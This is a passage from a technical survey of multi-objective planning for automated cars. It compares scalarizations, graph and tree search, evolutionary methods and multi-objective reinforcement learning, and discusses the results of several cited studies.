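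The designer doesn't know B's costs before finding B, and Razzaq and colleagues object that it is hard to tell which trade-off a given set of weights will produce. To get around this, the designer can base the weights on a target. If the target is a risk of 5, a lateness of 20 and a discomfort of 3, and the weights are the reciprocals of those numbers, then B scores 1.25, C scores 1.8 and A scores 2. B's score means that it exceeds the target by at most 25% on any objective.

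The weighted maximum considers only the worst term, so it can accept needless costs elsewhere. Suppose the car could also carry out a jerkier version of B, with the same risk and lateness but a discomfort of 4 instead of 3.5. With weights of 4 on risk and 1 on the other objectives, both versions score 25, because lateness is the largest term. The jerkier version is *weakly optimal*, meaning that no plan beats it on every objective at once, although B dominates it. (Under the stricter definition of dominance that Razzaq and colleagues use, it would stay on the front.)

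Wilde and colleagues prevent this by adding a small multiple, ρ, of the sum of all the costs. With ρ = 0.01, B scores 25.345, slightly lower than the jerkier version's 25.35. But ρ has to stay small, because with ρ = 1 the gap returns, with B scoring 59.5 and C scoring 53.

Wilde and colleagues compared the two scalarizations by drawing 200 random sets of weights for each of four problems. They rescaled the objectives and measured the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest plan found. They also measured coverage, the share of possible cost vectors that these plans dominate.

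| Problem | Largest gap (sum / maximum) | Coverage (sum / maximum) | Distinct plans (sum / maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths round two obstacles | 0.49 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 9 / 17 |
| Car on a three-lane road | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 22 / 29 |
| Graph, total closeness to obstacles | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 11 / 40 |
| Graph, smallest distance to an obstacle | 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 6 / 10 |

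In the driving problem, an automated car shared the road with one human driver and had four objectives: its heading, its position in the lane, its speed and its distance from the other car. Compared with the weighted sum, the weighted maximum barely improved coverage but nearly halved the largest gap. A designer who wants a good range of options would lose little by using the weighted sum, unless the trade-off they prefer lies in the gap, where the weighted sum can't find it.

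The weighted maximum is much harder to use than the weighted sum on a graph, but not fundamentally harder when the planner adjusts a continuous trajectory. In the continuous case, the planner minimizes an extra variable t, subject to the condition that every weighted cost is at most t, and existing solvers can handle this.

### The epsilon-constraint method

The *epsilon-constraint method* minimizes one objective and sets an upper limit on each of the others. For the blocked lane, the designer could minimize risk while limiting lateness to at most 30 and discomfort to at most 4. A and E are too late and D is too uncomfortable, which leaves B and C. The method selects B because it has the lower risk.

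This method can also find any non-dominated plan, since the designer could set the limits to that plan's costs. To trace the front without knowing those costs, the planner tries many combinations of limits. With three objectives, trying ten limits on each of the two constrained ones takes 100 runs, and adding a fourth objective raises this to 1,000. Some runs find nothing, such as those that limit lateness to 3 or less, and others find the same plan again.

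The spacing of the limits also matters. Suppose the designer leaves discomfort unlimited and tries lateness limits of 20 and 40. The first gives C and the second gives A, so the planner skips B.

The planner can return weakly optimal plans here too. The jerkier version of B meets the limits of 30 and 4 and has the same risk as B, so the planner may return either. A second run that holds risk at 6 and minimizes the sum of the other objectives would rule out the jerkier version.

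When two or more costs add up along a route, deciding whether any route on a graph meets the limits is *NP-hard*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Wilde and colleagues used this result to prove that minimizing the weighted maximum on a graph is also NP-hard.

### Searching a graph for the whole front

A road map is a graph, with junctions as nodes and stretches of road as edges. An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the best path it has found to each junction. This is safe for a weighted sum of the objectives, because any given route onward from the junction adds the same amount to every path that reaches it.

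Keeping only the best-scoring path to each junction isn't safe for the weighted maximum. Suppose one path reaches a junction with a risk of 2 and a delay of 5 minutes, and another arrives with a risk of 4 and a delay of 4 minutes. With equal weights, the second looks better because its maximum is 4 rather than 5. But if the only road onwards adds a risk of 5 and a minute of delay, the complete routes total (7, 6) and (9, 5), and the first is better because its maximum is 7 rather than 9. The search therefore has to keep both paths until the rest of the route is known.

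Multi-objective graph search does this at every junction. *Multi-Objective Search* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the basic approach to work by Hansen in 1980 and Martins in 1984. The best-known modern version is NAMOA*, a multi-objective form of the A* shortest-path algorithm. With the ordering that most recent versions use, it works like this:

1. Put the starting point in a queue as a path with no costs.
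2. For each path in the queue, work out an optimistic total by adding the lowest possible cost of the rest of the trip on each objective. For distance, this could be the straight line to the destination.
3. Take out the path with the lowest optimistic total on the first objective, using the other objectives in turn to break ties.
4. If a complete route is already at least as good as this optimistic total on every objective, discard the path.
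5. If the path has reached the destination, store it as a complete route.
6. Otherwise, extend it along every road from its last junction. Discard an extension if another path to the same junction is at least as good on every objective, and delete any waiting path that the extension dominates. Put the remaining extensions in the queue.
7. Stop when the queue is empty.

In the example, if a third path reached the junction with a cost of (4, 6), the search would drop it at step 6 because both of the other paths dominate it. *Asynchronous Parallel Search for Exact Multi-Objective Shortest Paths with Versioned Frontier Snapshots* (2026) gives the basic rule of all exact methods, which is that the search may drop a path only if another path to the same point is no worse on any objective. When the search ends, the stored routes cover the whole front, including unsupported plans such as B.

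The rule works for costs that add up, such as delay. Wilde and colleagues show that it also works for peaks, such as the highest jerk so far. It fails for averages. Suppose one path has an average jerk of 1 over one minute and another has 1.1 over ten minutes. The first is better on both comfort and time. But if both continue with a minute at an average jerk of 5, the first path's average rises to 3 and the second's only to about 1.5. A search that had discarded the second path would have lost the ride that is more comfortable by this measure.

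For trajectories, a node has to include more than position. A car that reaches the van at 10 km/h has different options from one that reaches it at 40 km/h, so the planner should compare only paths that arrive at about the same speed and, in traffic, at about the same time.

According to *Bridging Multi-Valued Heuristics and Dimensionality Reduction in Multi-Objective Search* (2026), the search spends most of its computing time comparing paths, because it has to check each new path against whole sets of earlier ones. A version called NAMOA*dr reduces this work by leaving the first objective out of the comparison. It can do this because step 3 takes paths in order of the first objective, so each path's value on that objective is at least as high as those of the paths before it, provided the optimistic estimates are consistent from one junction to the next. With two objectives, the search only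 has to compare the new path's second value with the lowest second value so far.

### How large the front can get

Faster comparisons don't help much if the front is enormous. Suppose a car drives down a street with a row of parked vans and can pass or wait at each one. Passing the first van adds 1 unit of risk and saves 1 second, and both amounts double with each van after that. Every combination of choices gives a different total risk, and each extra unit of risk saves one second, so no combination dominates another. With 10 vans, the front has 1,024 points, and with 20 it has more than a million. Any method that lists the whole front must therefore take time exponential in the number of vans.

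Fronts are usually smaller on real streets. If all 20 vans offered the same trade-off, only the number of vans passed would matter, and the front would have 21 points. Rounding also limits the size of the front. If the planner measures delay in whole seconds and no route is delayed by more than ten minutes, a front for risk and delay can have at most 601 points. This limit no longer holds when discomfort is added as a third objective, because routes with the same delay can trade risk against discomfort.

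Some algorithms use a similar idea but give up exactness. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes A*pex, which merges paths that end at the same node with similar costs and extends each merged group together. The resulting front contains fewer solutions, but the search has far fewer paths to extend.

### Finding one plan with the weighted maximum

A designer who already has a set of weights doesn't need the whole front. Wilde and colleagues' algorithm keeps several paths to each node, as NAMOA* does, but stops as soon as it dequeues a path to the destination. Its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case, so they also tested a version that stores a limited number of paths to each node.

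On graphs of 2,000 nodes, storing up to 50 paths per node gave costs within 0.1% of the best possible. The search took about 250 times as long as an ordinary shortest-path search, but less than three seconds. Adding the straight-line distance to the destination as an optimistic estimate brought the time below half a second. With this estimate, storing five paths per node gave nearly optimal results with almost no extra time.

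In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked how much a designer would lose by replacing the weighted maximum with a weighted sum that uses the same weights. They proved that, with n objectives, the resulting plan's weighted maximum is at most n times the best possible. With the weights that favour B above, the weighted sum gives A, whose weighted maximum is 1.6 times B's. The limit for three objectives is 3, which is too loose to be very reassuring.

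Their own algorithm starts with a complete route, cuts out a stretch, and reconnects the ends with a weighted-sum search using different weights. If the new route has a lower weighted maximum than any so far, the algorithm records it as the best. It sometimes continues from a worse route to avoid getting stuck.

This can work because an unsupported route may consist of supported parts. Suppose passing one van adds 8 units of risk and saves 10 minutes, while passing another adds 4 units and saves 6 minutes. Passing the second van saves more time per unit of risk, so if passing the first improves a weighted sum, passing the second does too. No single set of weights can therefore select the route that passes only the first van, although that route is non-dominated. Different weights for the two stretches can select it.

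Kalavadia and colleagues compared their method with an exact search on three sets of problems. These are the results for the largest graphs:

| Problem | Exact search | New method | Speedup | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2 objectives, 2,500 nodes | 41.4 s | 9.1 s | 4.5 times | 0.7% |
| Cluttered room, 3 objectives, 1,500 nodes | 84.5 s | 6.9 s | 12 times | 2.7% |
| Robot arm, 3 objectives, 7,500 nodes | 1,048.4 s | 2.7 s | about 380 times | 1.1% |

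They summarize this as a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude, though the speedup was smaller than that in the maze and larger for the robot arm. On the smallest mazes, the new method was only about twice as fast. They chose weights that made the weighted costs roughly equal. The exact search is usually slowest with such weights, so the speedup would probably be smaller for a designer who cares mostly about one objective.

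### Growing a tree of trajectories

A graph limits the car to a fixed set of positions and movements. Razzaq and colleagues' algorithm, POSST, works with continuous motion and respects limits on steering and acceleration. It builds a tree of trajectories from the car's present state by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a random state, such as a position and speed, and find the points of the tree near it.
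2. Remove the points that others nearby dominate, and pick one of the rest at random.
3. Apply a random control, such as a steering rate and a speed, for a random length of time.
4. Discard the result if the car would hit something.
5. Compare the new point with those already stored in its neighbourhood. Keep it if none of them dominates it and its costs are different enough from theirs, and remove any that it dominates.
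6. If the new point is in the goal region, add its trajectory to the list of solutions.

The single-objective algorithm on which POSST builds keeps only the cheapest point in each neighbourhood. Keeping several is what allows one tree to represent many trade-offs. (Two related algorithms, LEXSST and COSST, adapt the tree to priority orders and hard limits.)

With enough time, POSST will almost certainly find a trajectory close to every non-dominated one that has some room to spare around it. For each objective i, the cost is at most

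(1 + (δKᵢ + εᵢ) / Δᵢ) × the cost of the ideal trajectory.

Here δ is how far the trajectory may stray from the ideal one, and Kᵢ is how quickly the cost can change as the trajectory strays. εᵢ is the difference in cost below which the planner may treat two points as duplicates. The proof divides the ideal trajectory into segments, and Δᵢ is the lowest cost of any segment. If δKᵢ is 0.2, εᵢ is 0.1 and Δᵢ is 3, the trajectory costs at most 10% more than the ideal. A smaller ε gives a more accurate front but a larger tree and slower progress.

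This guarantee applies as planning time goes to infinity and doesn't cover the front's quality after 30 seconds. The proof also assumes that costs add up along the trajectory. One of the costs in the tests, 100 minus the smallest distance to an obstacle, does not, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those tests.

POSST still performed well in a simple setting where Razzaq and colleagues could calculate the true front. It found an average of 50 non-dominated trajectories in 60 seconds, which together dominated about 80% of the area dominated by the true front.

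They then compared one 30-second run of POSST with 101 weighted-sum runs of 30 seconds each. In a space with three ways round the obstacles, the weighted-sum runs found only two clusters of trajectories, at the extremes, while POSST found trade-offs across all three. In a more cluttered space with a car-like vehicle, POSST found 124 trade-offs and covered the front better than all 101 weighted-sum runs combined, although those had 101 times as much computing time.

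Part of this advantage comes from solutions that weighted sums miss, so the comparison doesn't show that POSST would beat a sweep of weighted maximums, which Razzaq and colleagues did not test. The obstacles were also stationary, which is a large simplification for a car in traffic.

### Evolving a population of plans

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of plans at once. The most widely used for several objectives is NSGA-II (the second Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm). It starts with random plans and makes new ones by combining pairs and changing some of their values at random. It sorts the old and new plans into layers. The non-dominated plans form the first layer, the plans that would be non-dominated without the first layer form the second, and so on. The best layers go on to the next round. If only part of a layer fits in the population, the algorithm keeps the plans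 whose objective values are farthest from those of their neighbours, so that the population stays varied.

Among the five plans, A, B, C and E form the first layer and D the second. B can survive because the sorting uses dominance rather than weights. But if only three plans could survive, B would be dropped, because NSGA-II favours plans at the extremes. It also does not guarantee how close its final population is to the true front.

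Li, Li and Ni (2021), in *Pareto-optimal lane-changing motion planning in mixed traffic*, used NSGA-II for a simulated car that must change lanes because of a crash ahead. The algorithm chooses when to start the lane change and what curve to follow. It has two objectives, one for the car itself and one for the vehicles behind it in the new lane. Each objective is already a weighted sum of comfort, efficiency and safety terms, so the Pareto front shows the trade-off between the car and those vehicles, but not the trade-off between comfort and safety.

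From each front, Li and colleagues took the plan closest to zero cost on both objectives and compared it with the plan that was best for the car alone. They report that the total cost fell by 10.94% to 48.66% across 20 settings. However, they divided each reduction by the new cost instead of the old one. Dividing by the old cost gives a range of 9.9% to 32.7%, with the total falling from 49.55 to 33.33 in the best case.

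In that best case, the car's own cost rose from 3.88 to 7.12 while the cost to others fell from 45.67 to 26.21. Other drivers benefit substantially, but this isn't evidence for computing a front, because a single-objective planner that minimized the total cost directly could have achieved a total at least as low. The front would be useful if someone wanted to see the options before deciding how considerate the car should be.

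### What fits in a planning cycle

A moving car typically revises its trajectory about every 0.1 seconds. POSST took 30 to 60 seconds in the tests above, and Razzaq and colleagues think faster hardware could bring it closer to real-time use. The method by Kalavadia and colleagues took 2.7 to 9.1 seconds to find a single plan on the largest graphs. Li and colleagues don't report how long their search took.

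Computing a single plan by weighted maximum may fit within a planning cycle. Wilde and colleagues' timings imply that an ordinary shortest-path search on their 2,000-node graphs took about a hundredth of a second, and that storing five paths per node added almost no time. A car could therefore run such a search for a few sets of weights in each cycle, if its graph is no larger and computing the edge costs doesn't take too long.

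The other practical option is to generate a limited list of candidates. Medina-Lee, Artuñedo and colleagues did this in *Merit-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Scenarios* (2021), both in simulation and with a Citroën DS3 on a test track. In each cycle, their planner generates 650 candidate trajectories by combining various paths and speeds. It discards paths that would hit an obstacle or turn too sharply, then scores the remaining trajectories on forward comfort, sideways comfort, safety and usefulness.

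Finding the non-dominated trajectories among 650 candidates takes at most 210,925 pairwise comparisons. With four scores per trajectory, that is fewer than a million numerical comparisons, which a modern processor can do in a few milliseconds. The car could therefore compute the exact front of its candidate list in every cycle, although the generator may have missed a better trajectory.

Medina-Lee and colleagues instead multiply the four scores, so that a candidate with a very low score on any of them does badly overall. Multiplying can also select some unsupported plans. Suppose each cost in the table of five plans becomes a score of 1 minus the cost divided by the highest cost in its column. The product of the three scores is 0.125 for B, 0.114 for C, 0.076 for A and 0 for D and E, so B wins without any tuning of weights. As with other rescaled scores, the result depends on the highest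 value in each column, and A would win if D were not in the table. Medina-Lee and colleagues avoid this by fixing the maximum values in advance.

Some choices can take longer than a tenth of a second. A passenger choosing a route before setting off can wait several seconds, which leaves time to search a moderately large graph. For common manoeuvres, Botros and colleagues suggest computing plans for a range of weights beforehand. A car could likewise store non-dominated ways of passing a van, but it would still have to recalculate their risk for the traffic it meets.

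## Computing non-dominated policies when outcomes are uncertain

The methods so far assume that the car can predict how each plan will perform on each objective. On a real street, an oncoming driver may slow down to let the car through or speed up to block it, and the van may leave at any moment. The car therefore needs a policy, which can respond to what happens, and the designer has to compare policies by their average performance on each objective.

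### The expected cost vector of a policy

In a multi-objective Markov decision process, each step has a list of costs, c(s, a), which depends on the state s and the action a. With a discount factor γ for later steps, the *expected cost vector* of a policy π is

V(π) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + ...],

where E is the average over everything that might happen when the car follows π. The sum runs separately for each objective.

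Suppose the policy is to pass a van promptly if the oncoming lane is clear and to wait otherwise, and the lane is clear for 70% of vans. If passing has the costs of plan C and waiting has those of plan A, the expected cost vector is 0.7 × (9, 4, 4) + 0.3 × (1, 40, 2), or (6.6, 14.8, 3.4). One policy dominates another when its expected cost vector dominates the other's.

### How randomizing fills the gaps

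A policy may also choose at random. The coin toss between A and C, which beat B on every objective, is therefore a policy that the car can follow, and it dominates B. With a biased coin that picks C with probability q, the expected cost vector is

(1 + 8q, 40 − 36q, 2 + 2q),

so the car can reach every point on the straight line between A and C.

The same is true of any two policies. The set of achievable vectors is therefore *convex*, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The front of a convex set has no dents, so it has no unsupported points like B. Every vector on the front has the lowest weighted sum for some set of weights.

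Most learned policies are *stationary*. The probabilities of their actions depend only on the present state, so they cannot depend on a coin toss made at the start of a trip. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the vectors these policies can achieve also form a convex set. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that the set was not convex and had blamed this for the failures of weighted sums.

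Like Skalse and Abate's proof, the result relies on the fact that expected costs depend only on how often the car takes each action in each state. Suppose the car reconsiders every ten seconds and γ is 0.9. If it tosses a coin once to decide whether to pass immediately or wait indefinitely, its expected discounted totals are 0.5 passes and 5 periods of waiting. A car without memory gets the same totals by passing with probability 1/11 at each decision.

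### What weighted sums still miss

For the blocked lane, weights of 13 on risk, 6 on lateness and 56 on discomfort give A, C and E the same total, 365, while B scores 424 and D scores 634. The front is therefore a flat triangle with A, C and E at its corners, and every random mixture of the three also scores 365. A alone is best if the weight on risk rises to 13.01, and C alone is best if it falls to 12.99.

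Almost every set of weights selects a corner in this way. At the exact weights where the corners tie, an algorithm may return any point on the triangle, including one the designer doesn't want. Lu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why weighted-sum algorithms find so few policies. The other is that most of these algorithms produce *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

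*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) shows how few policies such an algorithm can find in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). In the first benchmark, a submarine can go for any of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take more steps to reach. Shah and Jeewa trained the algorithm with 11 evenly spaced sets of weights and averaged the results over ten trials. It found two of the ten non-dominated policies with the weighted sum and three with the weighted maximum. Pareto Q-learning, which stores several non-dominated vectors for each action, found nine.

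This doesn't contradict the convexity proof, because all ten policies are deterministic. The weighted sum found the two extremes, one with a discounted treasure value of 1 and a step penalty of 1, and the other with a value of 18.61 and a penalty of 8.64. A submarine that goes for the far treasure on a third of its dives and the near one on the rest averages a value of 6.87 with a penalty of 3.55. If only averages matter, missing the policy with a value of 6.78 and a penalty of 7.46 is no loss, because this mixture dominates it.

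The weighted maximum can in principle select all ten. Its poor result probably comes partly from the learning algorithm, which scores each action by its future rewards and ignores what the submarine has already collected or used up. The best continuation under a weighted maximum depends on the costs so far, as with the paths to a junction in graph search. In a second benchmark with three objectives, the weighted sum found more solutions than the weighted maximum (12 versus 9 in Shah and Jeewa's table, but 14 versus 11 in their text).

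Lu and colleagues avoid ties by adding a bonus to the reward that is larger when the policy spreads its choices over several actions. Each set of weights then has a single best policy, which changes gradually as the weights change. With entropy, the usual bonus of this kind, the best policy gives every available action some probability. For the blocked lane, that would include the swerve D, so a designer would have to remove dangerous actions first.

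A designer may also have good reasons to avoid random behaviour. With a deterministic car, engineers can more easily repeat tests and investigators can more easily work out why it pulled out. If the car always faces the same five plans and may not randomize, B is on the front again. On real streets the loss from not randomizing may be small, because traffic varies. A car can pass when the gap in the oncoming traffic is longer than some threshold and wait otherwise. Each threshold gives a different deterministic policy, so the corners of the front may lie close together.

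### One passenger or a fleet

The coin toss beats B on average, but each passenger gets either A or C. We can compare the rides by their weighted maximum, using the earlier weights of 1/6 on risk, 1/25 on lateness and 1/3.5 on discomfort. If we treat each plan's costs as certain for now, A scores 1.60, B scores 1 and C scores 1.50.

| | B | Coin toss between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the average costs | 1.00 | 0.88 |
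| Average score of single rides | 1.00 | 1.55 |

The average costs of the coin toss are (5, 22, 3), so its largest weighted cost is 22/25, or 0.88, which is better than B's. But scored individually, half the rides get 1.60 and half get 1.50, for an average of 1.55, which is worse than B's. A's lateness offsets C's risk only when we average the costs over many rides.

This is the same choice as with squared delay, between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of the possible outcomes. Researchers call the first criterion *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*, where a "return" is the total reward of a trip. A weighted sum gives the same score under both criteria. With all weights at 1, for example, the coin toss scores 30.

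Here too, the average score suits a passenger taking one ride, and the score of the average costs suits a fleet operator who is responsible for total costs. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *It's a matter of timescale*. They would average outcomes before scoring them for a company that processes thousands of videos a day, and score each outcome before averaging for a patient who undergoes a treatment once.

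The choice depends on whether a good ride makes up for a bad one, however many rides there are. In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who makes the same journey every day and might want to balance the objectives over a longer period or within each journey. A fleet operator who cares about how each passenger is treated should average the scores, since one passenger's punctual ride does nothing for another who is late.

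Judging policies by their average outcomes rather than by single outcomes can also change the choice when no coin toss is involved. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which higher values are better and the utility is the sum of the squares of two objectives. One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first has the higher utility of averages, 18 against 12.02, but the second has the higher average utility, 19.4 against 19, because squaring makes the rare 10 count heavily.

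The designer also has to decide what counts as the outcome of a ride. The scores above use a 25% chance of being late as if it were a cost that the passenger experiences. In fact the passenger is either late or not. If we score what actually happens, a late ride has a lateness of 100 and a crash has a risk of 10 million on the scale of the table. The average score is then

- for A: 0.17 from crashes, 1.60 from late rides and 0.34 from the rest, or 2.11.
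- for B: 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, or 2.75.
- for C: 1.50, 0.16 and 1.10, or 2.76.

A now has the lowest score of the five plans, and B no longer leads. A designer who wants B must therefore be trying to limit the risk each ride poses to people, rather than bad outcomes themselves.

Averaging scores makes planning harder. Standard algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a policy into the reward for the current step and the expected value of what follows. A non-linear score, such as squared delay, can't be split this way unless the state includes the costs so far.

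The average cost vector is also no longer enough to choose between policies. The steady and variable routes from the squared-delay example are both 10 minutes late on average, but a passenger who can accept a delay of at most 5 minutes needs the variable route, which is sometimes on time, and one who can accept 15 needs the steady route. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* therefore compares whole probability distributions, and drops a policy only if another is at least as likely to do better than any given cost vector. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality in a similar way and names autonomous driving as a case where this matters.

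One scalarization may not fit every objective. Mertens and colleagues point out that the harm from an impact grows faster than its force, so many light bumps don't add up to one heavy crash. Harm therefore has to be scored at each step, before summing. Lateness can be measured only over a whole trip, and an operator's limit on crashes may apply to a year. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods scalarize on only one of these timescales, although a single problem may need all three.

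### Coverage sets

A designer who doesn't yet know the weights can compute a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights in a weighted sum. For the blocked lane, A, C and E are enough. If the preference might take another form, such as a weighted maximum, the designer needs a *Pareto coverage set*, which contains a policy for every vector on the front.

Without randomizing, the Pareto coverage set for the five plans is A, B, C and E. Randomizing among plans produces a front with infinitely many points, but a fleet operator who cares only about averages can keep just A, C and E and choose among them at random, with probabilities that give the desired averages.

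### One network for all weights

Training a separate policy for each set of weights takes a lot of computation, and policies for similar weights have much in common. Researchers therefore often train a single network that takes the weights as an input. A typical procedure is:

1. Pick a set of weights at random at the start of each simulated drive.
2. Give the policy network the present state and the weights, and let it choose the actions.
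3. Record the cost of each step separately for each objective.
4. Train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the total future cost on each objective.
5. Multiply these predictions by the weights, and adjust the policy network so that actions with a low weighted total become more likely.

After training, the user can change the weights, even during a drive. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also trained their network on rewards that were not weighted sums of the objectives. They report that the additional rewards improved results, including when training covered only a few sets of weights.

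With a weighted sum, the ideal policy jumps from corner to corner as the weights change. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this by using a smoothed weighted maximum of the expected costs. In terms of costs, it is

score = τ log Σ exp(wᵢ(Vᵢ − zᵢ) / τ),

where Vᵢ is the policy's expected cost on objective i and zᵢ is a value at least as low as any policy can achieve. τ sets the amount of smoothing, and as it approaches zero, the score approaches the largest weighted difference. Kubo and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions, each set of positive weights has exactly one best cost vector. This vector is on the front and moves gradually as the weights change.

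For the blocked lane, with the same weights of 1/6, 1/25 and 1/3.5, no smoothing and every zᵢ set to zero, the best policy uses A on 46.5% of rides, C on 51.6% and E on 1.9%, and scores 0.861. This point lies inside the triangle, so it would never be the only optimum of a weighted sum. But the method scores average costs, so it doesn't protect a passenger who cares how a single ride turns out.

### Measuring the quality of a front

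Researchers most often compare the sets of policies that different algorithms find by their *hypervolume*, the size of the region of cost vectors that a set dominates, up to a reference point with high costs. If we consider only risk and lateness, with a reference point of (10, 50), A and C together dominate an area of 126, and adding B raises it to 171, an increase of 36%. With a reference point of (20, 50), adding B raises the area from 586 to 631, an increase of only 8%.

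The hypervolumes in the submarine benchmark were so close (778 for the weighted sum, 779 for the weighted maximum and 802 for Pareto Q-learning) because the farthest treasure alone accounts for about 770. An algorithm that misses most of the front can therefore still score well.

The *expected utility* of a set of policies is the best weighted total that any of them achieves, averaged over random weights. Since a weighted sum is always lowest at a corner, filling in the rest of the front barely changes this measure. That fits the results of Kubo and colleagues, who compared six methods on eight benchmarks with discrete actions. Their main method had an average rank of 1.75 by hypervolume, against 4.25 for the plain weighted sum. By expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error.

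Both measures depend only on the set of results, not on which weights produced them. A network that drove fast when the weights favored comfort and gently when they favored speed would score as well as one that did the opposite.

### Do the weights change the behaviour as intended?

To check this, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, trained agents on three computer games with three objectives each. They trained 30 agents with each algorithm, selected the best, and ran it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. For each objective, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and the result. A value of 1 means a higher weight always went with a better result, and −1 means it always went with a worse one.

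| Game | Rank correlation for the three objectives | Hypervolume, agent given weights | Hypervolume, ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| MOBA (a team battle game) | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.33 |

The weights steered the agent fairly well in Tetris. In Snake, putting more weight on one of the objectives tended to worsen the result on it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the reward caused this. The ordinary agent, which received no weights and so couldn't be steered, still had the higher hypervolume in two of the three games.

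Because the weights add up to 1, raising one lowers the others, and even a perfect policy may respond to those changes. Its rank correlation can therefore be somewhat below 1, though −0.66 is hard to explain this way.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, also measured side effects. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with five adjustable features, such as arm swing and smoothness, and compared several ways of combining the objectives during training. In one of two test systems, adding up the rewards at the start gave a strong response to each weight (0.45 on their scale) but changed the other objectives by an average of 0.29. Keeping the objectives separate until a later stage of the calculation reduced the response to 0.23 and the side effects to 0.11.

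In the other system, combining the objectives later again reduced the side effects, but the responses were nearly equal. No method was best on every measure, and the results of a preliminary check in a driving simulator were also mixed. Some side effects are unavoidable because a policy on the front can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. For example, a passenger who asks for a smoother ride should expect it to be slower, but should not expect more swerving.

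### Lane changes among drivers of unknown temperament

An early driving study by Sunberg and Kochenderfer shows how to compare planners without choosing weights. In its freeway simulations, the car can measure the positions and speeds of other vehicles, but not how timid or aggressive their drivers are. This makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The car has to act on a *belief*, which assigns probabilities to the hidden parts of the state, and it can update this belief as it observes the traffic.

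The study compares five planners:

- One assumes that every driver is average.
- One treats each driver's temperament as if it changed at random at every step, so there is nothing to learn.
- One estimates each driver's temperament and plans as if the estimate were exact.
- One, called QMDP, considers the whole belief but assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step.
- One, called POMCPOW, keeps the uncertainty in its simulations of the future.

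Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner with five penalty weights and plotted the share of successful lane changes against the share of runs with an unsafe event. Comparing planners at a single weight may not show which is better, because one may be safer and another more successful. If one planner's curve is better along its whole length, the designer can prefer that planner regardless of how they weigh safety against success.

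Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%. Its advantage over QMDP and the planner with exact estimates depended on whether a driver's habits were related to one another. When they were unrelated, POMCPOW did clearly better than QMDP, which did clearly better than the planner with exact estimates. When they all followed from a single level of aggressiveness, a few observations were enough to estimate that level, and all three planners came close to one that knew every driver's temperament in advance.

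Some of the curves had dents, although each point came from minimizing a weighted sum, which should produce none. The planners only approximate the best policy, and their search is partly random. The reward also penalized every unsafe step, while the plots counted each unsafe run only once. A dent in a measured front can come from errors in planning or measurement, so it is not by itself a sign of unsupported policies.

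The simulated drivers never crashed, because Sunberg and Kochenderfer had no suitable model of how people behave just before a collision. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s. The halved rate is therefore a reduction in hard braking and slow driving, and may not mean half as many crashes.

### A car that changes style during the drive

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive in CARLA using objective weights as one of its inputs. The network also receives camera images in which each pixel has a label such as road or vehicle, the car's motion, the speed limit and the next point on the route. The user sets four weights, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness (which rewards hard acceleration and sharp turning).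 A separate reward for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying in lane has a fixed weight.

Surmann and colleagues tested the weights by setting each one to six levels between 0 and 1, with 20 drives at each level and the other weights chosen at random, for a total of 480 drives. They then compared the lowest and highest levels. A higher weight on speed raised the average speed, a higher weight on comfort lowered both speed and jerk, and a higher weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk. A higher weight on efficiency reduced acceleration but did not significantly change speed. The other differences were all statistically significant, so the weights had the intended effects.

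Surmann and colleagues trained ten agents and tested each on seven routes of 300 to 800 metres with 540 sets of weights. The agents drove poorly, completing 57% of the route on average. Their driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other infractions, averaged 42%. The study left out traffic lights, and the agents ignored them.

Surmann and colleagues conclude that the agent adapts its style while driving robustly. The claim about style is well supported, but a car that completes little more than half of a short route is not robust. The averages also combine all 540 sets of weights, so they can't show whether the car crashes more often when the user asks for aggressive driving. A fixed weight on safety doesn't rule this out, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in style can outweigh an added risk of collision.

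## Setting hard limits and priorities among objectives

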